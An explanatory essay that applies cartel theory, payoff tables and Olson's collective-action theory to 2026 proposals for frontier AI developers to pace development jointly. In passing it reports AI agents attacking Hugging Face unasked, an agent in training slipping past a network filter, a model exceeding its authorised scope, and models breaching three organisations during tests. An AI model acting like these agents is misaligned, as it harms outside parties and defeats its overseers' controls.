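# Cartel Theory and Collective Action Applied to Restraint Among AI Developers

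## What a restraint agreement between AI developers would be

A restraint agreement between AI developers is an understanding, written or tacit, by which companies that build advanced AI models slow their development, or keep a costly safety standard, on condition that the others do the same. It resembles a cartel, a group of competing firms that agree to compete less, most often by charging a higher price or selling less than each would choose on its own. All the members earn more while everyone complies, but any one of them would earn even more by breaking the terms while the rest keep them. Economists have long studied when that temptation destroys a cartel. Their research gained a new application in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said that they would like to slow down together.

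### The proposals of 2026

In June Anthropic said it would convene governments, researchers and rival companies over the coming months to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers asked only that Washington back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and Fortune (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague. They said they were turning to Washington because each company and each country is under "intense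 competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted the same thing sooner. In a letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all the leading laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

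Eight days later Amodei published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
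- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some forms of this are "legally challenging", he wrote, and will need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if the companies spent that time on safety research.

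*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that leaders of three other developers replied the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Within three days, President Trump had called fear of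 AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

On 30 November Anthropic partly took up the dare by delaying the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage when a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law, including speed limits on self-improvement, and repeated that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and OpenAI's president,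 Greg Brockman, responded within hours with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

So the common claim that no company can slow down alone needs some qualification. Anthropic evidently thinks it can do so for six weeks. That doesn't show that it could do so for a year, and Amodei thinks only a law would get the whole industry to slow down.

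### Who the parties would be

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Berkowitz counts four big laboratories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Meta is a reasonable fifth, since its chief scientist signed the July statement and it took part in White House talks on a voluntary accord on safety controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the talks took place on 3 December and also included SpaceX, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia.

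The agreement could include fewer developers. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. If so, only two parties would be essential. Chinese developers could also be included. Amodei treats them as a limit on any American agreement. He wrote in September that if US companies slow down by more than their current lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The number of parties matters because an agreement between two firms behaves very differently from one among six.

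### What they might agree on

"Slowing down" can mean several promises. Developers could limit training by postponing a training run, capping its computing power, or waiting before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's November measures are of this kind. They address Amodei's greatest worry, AI that speeds up AI research, but they also require the greatest sacrifice, because the company ends up with a weaker model than it could have had.

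Developers could instead delay releases. Musk leaned toward this option soon after his endorsement, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Release dates are public, so the promise is easy to check. But a company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one, so delaying releases alone would not slow self-improvement.

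A shared safety standard would specify which tests a company must run, which safeguards it must install, and how well it must guard the model against theft. It would set no limit on speed, but it would slow everyone indirectly because the work takes time. Agreeing on what the standard should contain and who should judge compliance is difficult. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how, in July, Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even developers who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

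Lastly, they could agree to run at full speed until a model crosses some threshold in a test, and then pause. This is attractive to sign because it requires no immediate restraint. For the same reason, signing is little evidence that the developers would keep the agreement. The trigger can also be rivals' conduct. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer's statement that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

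### Two developers, four outcomes

Game theory describes such situations by listing what each party can do and what it earns from every combination of choices. Take two developers, A and B. Each can race (develop at full speed) or pace (advance no faster than its safety work does). Each cell of the table shows hypothetical yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's first and B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
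|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B paces, A earns 10 by pacing and 14 by racing. If B races, A earns 3 by pacing and 6 by racing. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and earn 6, though both would prefer the 10 they would earn if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 10 to 14 by racing. A signed promise to pace makes no difference unless something attached to it changes these payoffs.

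The profit from racing alone might fall from 14 to 8, with the other profits unchanged, if large customers dropped the developer that raced or a court fined it.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B paces, A now does best to pace too, since 10 beats 8. If B races, A still does best to race, since 6 beats 3. The game has two Nash equilibria, joint pacing and joint racing, and economists call it an assurance game. Neither developer wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, but each fears being the only one to slow down. Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from pacing and 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from racing, so pacing is better when *p* is above 0.6. Good evidence about B's intentions could be enough to persuade A to pace. In the prisoner's dilemma it would not be, because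 A does better by racing even when it is certain that B will pace.

The risk of slowing down alone doesn't show whether the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both tables a developer that paces alone gets 3 when it could have had 6. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) relies on that risk when it calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in how a company would behave if it were sure that all the others had slowed, and there is little evidence about this except the companies' own statements. The conditional pledge that Lawfare quotes fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to make the same pledge, since it gains most when the others believe it.

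Some companies may also prefer that everyone race rather than that everyone pace themselves, in which case they have nothing to agree on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi raises roughly this point by asking whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, but his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that careful developers can build it safely, would remain.

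The answer may also differ between companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states and finds four cases, depending on their capability gap and how they weigh a catastrophe against the prize. In "Safe Harmony", both pause of their own accord. In "Preemption", a race is the only stable outcome, even if both sides admit that it will probably end in ruin. In "Trust", both prefer a joint pause but fear exploitation, which is the assurance game again. In the fourth case, the leader is willing to pause, but the laggard still expects to gain more by racing to close the gap. The New Indian Express reads Amodei's September essay as a response to this fourth case, with China as the laggard.

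### How far the likeness to a price cartel goes

The first table also describes a price cartel if "paces" is read as "charges the agreed high price" and "races" as "undercuts". Each member gains when the others hold back, and gains more if it is the only one that doesn't. Critics of the September proposals have made the same comparison. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) remarks that people would call such an announcement a cartel in any other sector, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the resulting rules would protect established companies from newcomers. These criticisms concern the developers' motives and who would lose out. But a sincere signer and a cynical one have the same temptation to defect, meaning to break the agreement while others keep it, if their profits are the same.

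Members of real cartels also play a repeated game, in which they face the same decision many times and each can respond to what the others did before. Suppose A and B both pace, and each will race forever once the other has raced. Under the first table, a developer that defects gains 4 in the first year (14 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every year after that (6 instead of 10). If it cares enough about the later years, it keeps the agreement even without a court to enforce it, which is the main reason cartels can survive.

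Restraint among AI developers differs from a price cartel in two ways, which have opposite effects. The first is the source of the benefit. A price cartel's extra profit comes from its customers, whereas the gain from pacing may consist largely of avoiding a disaster. Suppose that, in the first table, racing by even one developer exposes both to an accident with an expected loss of 6 each. The lone racer's profit falls from 14 to 8, the lone pacer's falls from 3 to −3, and joint racing brings 0. Pacing is now the best answer to pacing, as it would be with any shared loss above 4. The danger alone has turned the dilemma into an assurance game. Pacing is still not the best answer to racing, because a developer whose rival races bears the accident risk either way and earns 3 more by racing too. The argument also requires the companies to bear the loss themselves. Amodei's example is a swarm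 of agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and most of that would fall on other people.

The other departure is that the race may end. Cement sellers can expect next year's market to look much like this year's. But if the first company to reach some level of AI gains a lead that nobody can overturn, its rivals can't punish it afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this as a repeated game with a prize *B* for finishing. Two safe developers finish together after *W* rounds on average and split the prize, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round. An unsafe developer that works *s* times as fast as a safe rival finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and takes the whole prize, earning *sB*/*W* per round, or 2*s* times as much. If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster (*s* = 1.5), the prize is worth three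 times as much to it per round. An earlier paper on the same model, *To regulate or not* (2019), examines whether a strategy that usually sustains cooperation, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, still does so when the unsafe player may reach the prize first.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when the final round is known. If A and B both know that the tenth round is the last, neither fears later punishment, so both race in it. Restraint in the ninth round then earns no reward in the tenth, so they race in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But nobody knows when the AI race would end, or whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats as a key issue. What companies and governments believe about this already matters. "Whoever wins AI, wins,"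 Trump said in September. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance of this year deciding everything will discount next year's punishment by at least a fifth.

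## Olson's theory of who pays for a shared benefit

A developer might slow down even if it expected no rival to follow, provided it gained enough from its own restraint. The economist Mancur Olson worked out when this happens in any group with a common interest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he disputed the assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. Producers who would all profit from a tariff still need someone to pay for the lobbying, and each would rather let the others pay. The tariff is a collective good, a benefit that every member of a group receives, whether or not they helped pay for it. Olson pointed out that even with the help of patriotism, no major state in modern history has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions.

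### When one member pays alone

Let *V* be the whole group's gain from the collective good, *C* its cost, and *F* one member's share of the gain. A member that provides the good alone receives *F* × *V* and pays all of *C*, so it has a net gain only if *F* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose a safety measure would cost 30 and be worth 100 to all AI developers together, because it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all. With three equal developers, each gets 33.3, so any one of them would gain by paying the full 30. With four, each gets 25, so none will act alone, even though the group gives up a net gain of 70. But if one of ten developers gets 40% of the benefit, it receives 40 and will pay the 30 itself, while the other nine receive 60 between them and pay nothing.

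That developer will still do less than the group wants. Suppose each month of restraint costs 15 and is worth less than the month before.

| Month | Gain to all developers | Gain to the developer with 40% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 22 | 15 |
| 2 | 45 | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 15 |

The developer stops after two months because the third would bring it only 12, although the group would gain most from four. In Olson's terms, a member stops where *F* times the group's marginal gain equals the marginal cost, whereas the group does best where the whole marginal gain equals the marginal cost. Nobody else will add the third month, since every other share is smaller. The remedy is to split the cost of each extra month in proportion to each member's gain. The large developer would then pay 6 for the third month and receive 12, and all ten would want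 exactly four months. But somebody has to negotiate that split and make the others pay.

Olson's condition is much harder to meet for a slowdown than for something that one company can supply to everybody, such as a published safety technique. A developer that slows down can't remove the danger from its rivals' models, so it can't supply the whole benefit as a landowner can by building a bridge for the valley. If five developers contribute equally to a danger, and ending it would be worth 100 to the group, one developer's restraint may be worth only 20 to the group. A developer that receives 40% of the group's benefit would then get 8 from its own restraint.

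### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by what their members would do without coercion or outside rewards:

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone, so somebody probably will.
- In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members that they notice whether any one of them contributes. They may or may not obtain the good, and they need at least some tacit coordination to do so.
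- In a latent group, nobody notices one member's contribution. Such a group gets nothing without selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that fall only on those who do, or do not, contribute.

Four to six frontier developers are clearly not a latent group. Under the numbers above, five equal developers would each get 20 from a measure costing 30, so they would be an intermediate group. If one of them got more than 30% of the gain, the group would be privileged.

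Olson thought the higher cost of organising more members also made larger groups worse off. As evidence he cited the sociologist John James, who found that in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, against 14 for those that didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the bank may have chosen the size to suit the task. Its secretary told James that committees should be small when you expect action from them.

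The developer with the 40% share also illustrates what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small, in which the member with the most to gain carries most or all of the cost. He put the word in quotation marks because he intended no moral judgment. He suggested that this could explain why large countries pay disproportionately for NATO and the United Nations. Bargaining doesn't help the large member much. If it threatens to contribute less unless the others contribute more, they know that it would suffer most from carrying out the threat.

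### Safety is shared but customers are not

Olson also treated a high price as a collective good, since every seller benefits from it, including those that did nothing to raise it. A firm raises the price by selling less. Suppose cutting an industry's output by 1% raises the price by 4%. A firm with a quarter of the market can make that cut alone by reducing its own output by 4%, and it breaks even if production costs are negligible. A smaller firm would have to cut its output by a larger percentage to raise the price as much, so it would lose money.

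The price differs from a tariff or a safer industry because only so many units can be sold at it. Olson called it an exclusive collective good, because whatever one firm sells the others cannot. Sellers therefore want as few rivals as possible, but they need nearly all their existing rivals to comply. A single holdout can expand at their expense, unless its own costs rise steeply as it grows, and it can demand a large part of the gain in return for joining. By contrast, a lobbying group seeks an inclusive good. New members take little or nothing from the old ones and share the costs, so the group welcomes them, but it can still succeed if a few stay out. The same organisation may pursue both kinds of good. Olson's example is labour unions, which preach working-class solidarity and also set apprenticeship rules that keep workers out of a trade.

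Restraint among AI developers combines a shared benefit with competition for customers. Every developer benefits if fewer models cause disasters, and one company's safety takes nothing from another's. But customers can move from a developer that has slowed down to one that hasn't. In an example with five developers, each one that slows spends 10 and provides a safety benefit worth 6 to each of the five, including itself. Each one that races takes 5 in business from each one that has slowed. The table shows each developer's gain or loss compared with a race among all five.

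| Developers that slow | Each that slows, if customers stay put | Each that slows, if customers move | Each that races, if customers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −24 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | −13 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 33 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 44 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | none left |

If customers never switched developers, any two developers could slow down together and be better off than in a full race, but if customers can switch, it takes at least four. The fifth would then earn 44 by racing and only 20 by joining, so it would need to be paid at least 24 to join. The other four could afford this, because its joining would raise their combined gain by 44. Nobody knows how much business a real developer would lose by slowing down, but the more it would lose, the closer a slowdown comes to Olson's exclusive case. A slowdown needs nearly every developer to take part, whereas sharing information about attacks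 can work with only a few.

### Whether larger groups really do worse

Olson's conclusion that larger groups serve their common interests less well has met many objections. Using Olson's own framework, Chamberlin found in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974) that the total amount provided rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones, where each new member leaves less for the others. With inclusive goods, members who receive some of the good for free usually cut their own contributions by less than they have received. If a newcomer supplies one unit and the rest cut back by 0.8 between them, the total rises by 0.2. By this reasoning, a sixth developer should add to the industry's safety work but make it harder for developers to hold back sales.

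Olson had conceded something like this in a footnote. A member who would buy a cheap good alone will still buy it when millions more join the group, provided the cost stays the same. He thought such cases trivial in practice, because the amount bought would be a tiny fraction of what the larger group needed. So his claim about a growing shortfall can hold even where his claim about the total fails.

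The political theorist Russell Hardin asked instead how small a part of the group would gain by paying for everyone. In a group of ten equal developers, with *V* at 100 and *C* at 30, no developer will act alone, but four that split the cost pay 7.5 each and get 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that the four can't punish the other six by withdrawing without hurting themselves. Each of the four still has a reason to stay, because if one left, the other three would pay 10 each to receive 10 and would gain nothing by continuing. The encyclopedia adds that free riding is harder still in a pair whose members can agree to act only together. That would matter a great deal if Alberto is right that only Anthropic and OpenAI count at the frontier.

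Sociologists objected that large groups do act, and often act more than small ones. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Oliver and Marwell traced Olson's mistake to costs. They said his argument holds when the cost of a good grows in proportion to the number of people who share it. But many goods cost the same however many people share them, and then a larger group is more likely to contain someone able and willing to pay. In one of their examples, one user in a hundred would pay the whole fee to connect a computer centre to an early academic network. A centre with 10 users then has about a 10% chance of being connected, one with 100 users has about a 60% chance, and one with 1,000 is almost certain to be connected. Larger groups may even need fewer contributors. In another example, users are raising $125 for a program, and would give $5 on average but in very unequal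 amounts. A group of 100 needs at least 15 contributors, but a group of 10,000 needs only 7 because it contains more people willing to give large sums.

This argument works well for social movements but less well for AI developers. Even if each of five companies had a 10% chance of being willing to provide the benefit alone, the chance that at least one would is only 41%. The cost of slowing down also rises with the number of rivals, because customers have more places to go. Restraint among AI developers is the same sort of collective action as Olson's main example, firms that restrict production together. Oliver and Marwell accepted his logic for that example, though they remarked that it was hardly the sort of collective action that interests sociologists.

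In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray modelled groups that compete for a prize, where each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Their result depends on α, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when a member's effort rises by 1%. If α is at least 1, a larger group is more likely to win even when the prize is a fixed sum of money that the members must divide. If α is below 1, the larger group still has the advantage when the part of the prize that doesn't shrink as the group grows makes up at least 1 − α of the prize's value to a member. Larger groups benefit because dividing the work among more people lowers its total cost. If cost is the square of effort (which gives an α of 1), one person who supplies ten units bears a cost of 100, while ten people who supply one each bear 10 in total.

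A group can be more likely to win without its members being better off. Esteban and Ray also proved that each member's expected payoff falls with group size when the prize is wholly private and rises when it is wholly public. Their model suits a campaign for a federal pacing law, in which developers would face opponents and benefit from more allies. It suits the slowdown itself less well, because the members compete with each other.

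*Group Size and Collective Action* compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their community forests, and found that medium-sized villages organised the monitoring much better than either small or large ones. Success therefore didn't decline steadily with group size. But the villagers, unlike AI developers, weren't competing with one another for customers.

### The companies that held back alone in 2026

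Several developers held back in 2026 without an agreement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its flagship model that hadn't reliably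 stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

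Although these companies resemble the large member of a privileged group, restraint may also spare a company a private loss, *L*, such as a lawsuit, a stolen model or the departure of nervous customers. The company then gains by holding back alone if *F* × *V* + *L* > *C*. A developer with a 20% share of a gain of 100 won't give up 30 for shared safety alone, but it will if *L* is more than 10. If *L* is above 30, it will hold back even if it gets nothing from the shared safety.

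The private explanation fits these cases better. Each pause followed a problem with the company's own models, and most covered only the work that seemed dangerous. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident of its additional safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. It had its own reasons to be careful. Senator Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026), and a company whose agents can slip past its network controls has to worry about its own systems as well as other people's. Meta is an even clearer case, because Mark Zuckerberg said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September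 2026).

Anthropic's policy supports the same conclusion. In February it dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This made its general restraint depend on its rivals, but when its own models broke into other organisations, it paused some of its training without waiting for rivals to act.

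None of this rules out a concern for shared safety, and a pause that protects one company from lawsuits may protect everyone else too. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the best candidate for a pause with a shared motive, because it came out of the debate about pacing rather than from an accident. But Anthropic's reputation was also at stake, because Sacks had publicly dared it to act. The delay was also short, between a ninth and a seventeenth of the extra year or two that Amodei had in mind. Olson would have expected a gap like this from a company that bears the whole burden of its restraint and receives only part of the benefit.

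## Whether slowing down raises the firms' joint profits

A developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, but developers wouldn't necessarily all earn more if they slowed down together. Firms form price cartels because they earn more by raising prices together. For AI developers, the effect of a joint slowdown on profits depends on how progress affects the whole industry's sales and costs.

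### How an output cartel makes money

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 130 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total number they sell. If each firm chooses its best output given the other's, both sell 40 units at a price of 50, and each earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. If they agree to sell only 30 each, the price rises to 70 and each earns 60 × 30 = 1,800.

Each firm would now like to sell more. One extra unit from firm A lowers the price from 70 to 69. A earns 59 on the new unit and loses 1 on each of its other 30, so it gains 29. B loses 30, because its 30 units also sell for 1 less. Their joint profit falls by 1, but A has no reason to care about B's loss. If B still sold 30 units, A would do best to sell 45, which would give A a profit of 2,025 and leave B with 1,350.

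Slower AI development mainly limits quality rather than output, because a developer that stops improving its models can still sell as much use of the old ones as its computers can handle. In the same example, suppose a new version of the product is worth 24 more per unit to every buyer. The table shows what A and B earn before paying for its development, if they keep competing as before.

| | B keeps the old version | B develops the new one |
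|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old version** | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,024, 3,136 |
| **A develops the new one** | 3,136, 1,024 | 2,304, 2,304 |

If both firms develop it, each earns 704 more, before development costs, than if neither does. At a development cost of 400 each, an agreement to hold it back would lose them money. At a cost of 1,000, each ends up with 1,304, compared with 1,600 if neither develops it. Both would still develop it, because a firm that develops alone makes 2,136 after costs, and one that gets left behind makes only 1,024. A joint slowdown therefore works like a cartel only at the higher cost.

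### Where the gains and losses come from

A joint slowdown affects the developers' combined profit in five main ways.

| Effect of a joint slowdown | Combined profit | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Less spending on training and data centres | Rises | How much spending the developers avoid rather than postpone |
| Existing models earn for longer | Rises | How quickly new models would have replaced them |
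| Developers take less business from each other | No direct change | One developer's gain is another's loss |
| The whole market grows more slowly | Falls | How much new business better models would have brought in |
| The shared risk of disaster falls | Rises | How much of the damage the developers would bear themselves |

A model that costs 10 to develop and earns 8 a year loses 2 if its successor replaces it after one year, but makes 6 if it lasts for two. Profit that one developer takes from another doesn't change their joint profits, but it is a large part of why they race. In the example above, the firm that develops alone gains 1,536 before costs, 576 of which comes from its rival's profits.

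Leaving disaster risk aside, a joint slowdown raises the developers' joint profits only if progress mostly moves customers between rivals, or if progress costs more than the market growth it brings is worth. Even then, the developers might not keep the savings, because if they can't compete by building better models, they may compete harder on price.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Under that assumption, slowing down could either raise or lower the firms' joint profits.

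### What the revenue figures suggest

Recent figures suggest the market is growing. Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, according to a machine-generated transcript from the World Economic Forum. He attributed this growth to more capable models. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) exceeded $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

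OpenAI was growing too. Its annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026) and over $40 billion by August (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). If better models only moved customers between these two companies, one would have shrunk as the other grew. But some of the growth may have come from customers only starting to use what older models could already do, and a slowdown wouldn't prevent that growth.

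The possible savings are also large. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). But this covers far more than training frontier models, and an existing data centre costs nearly as much to own whether or not anyone trains a new model in it. A slowdown also wouldn't remove the cost of running models for customers. Anthropic reportedly cut its forecast gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service, from 50% to 40% because these costs were higher than expected, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

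Slowing down seems unlikely to raise joint profits in an industry whose sales multiply within a year, though revenue isn't profit and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that growth depends on the next model. A slowdown is more likely to raise profits if a disaster would cost the developers a lot, or if growth levels off while training costs keep rising.

### Releasing too early and releasing too late

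The risk of disaster can make waiting profitable even if it saves nothing on research. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare what two competing developers do with what would maximise their joint profit. Each developer can release its technology now, or test it privately for one period and then decide. A safe technology earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. If both developers are in the market, they split it, but one that released a safe technology first keeps more than half when its rival follows. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe, costs its developer *L*, or half of *L* in a shared market, and is then withdrawn.

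Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe and *L* is 4.5. Releasing now has an expected profit of 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 for a developer alone in the market. If testing would reveal every danger, the two would earn most by both waiting. But going first brings a larger share of the later market if both technologies turn out to be safe, which has a probability of 72% when their risks have a correlation of 0.5. If the second period counts as much as the first, the result depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps:

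- If it keeps 70%, going first is worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 in later profit. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so each developer releases early whatever the other does.
- If it keeps 60%, going first is worth 0.072, which is too little for a developer to release early alone. But if both release, they split the expected loss and bear only 0.05 each, so each prefers to release if it expects the other to. Both waiting and both releasing are equilibria, and Choi and colleagues attribute the second to fear of missing out.
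- If it keeps 55%, going first is worth only 0.036, and both wait.

Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both developers release early even though their joint profit would be highest if neither did. Such a race is more likely when the developers' technologies are more similar, because two developers with similar risks are more likely to both be safe and to compete in the later market.

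Competition can also make developers wait too long. Suppose the technologies are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, the chance of danger is 24%, and private tests catch 80% of unsafe technologies. One developer's release then shows both of them whether their technology is safe. With *L* still at 4.5 and a first mover that keeps 60%, the model gives these expected profits:

| | B releases now | B waits |
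|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | 0.220, 0.220 | 0.136, 0.304 |
| **A waits** | 0.304, 0.136 | 0.186, 0.186 |

Each developer prefers to let the other run the experiment, so both wait, although both would earn more by releasing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which restraint is the defection, so two developers that coordinated purely for profit would speed up.

The model covers when to release a technology that already exists. It includes no training costs and no race to build the next system, so it applies better to delayed releases than to slower research. Its joint profits also leave out effects on the public. If a catastrophe costs society 9, and a safe technology benefits consumers as much as it profits its developer, a single developer's incentives match society's only when its liability is 4.5. With a lower liability, it would take risks that society wouldn't want, even without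 competitors.

### Two earlier accounts of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model two countries rather than two companies. Whichever country first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks) receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either one accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

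(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 18. At a danger cost of 10, each country earns 70 if both hold back, but could earn 78 by accelerating alone. At a cost of 25, it would earn 63 by accelerating alone, so holding back is the best response to a rival that does the same. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of the assurance game described earlier.

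In this version, the two countries always share the same total prize, so racing can only shift it from one to the other and add danger. Joint restraint always benefits them because neither gains from having AGI sooner. A second version drops that assumption and lets both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in every round before AGI arrives. If AGI is likely to be far off, and each country would respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating forever, cooperation lasts when each earns more per round if both hold back than if both race. For companies, that again depends on whether progress expands the market by more than it costs.

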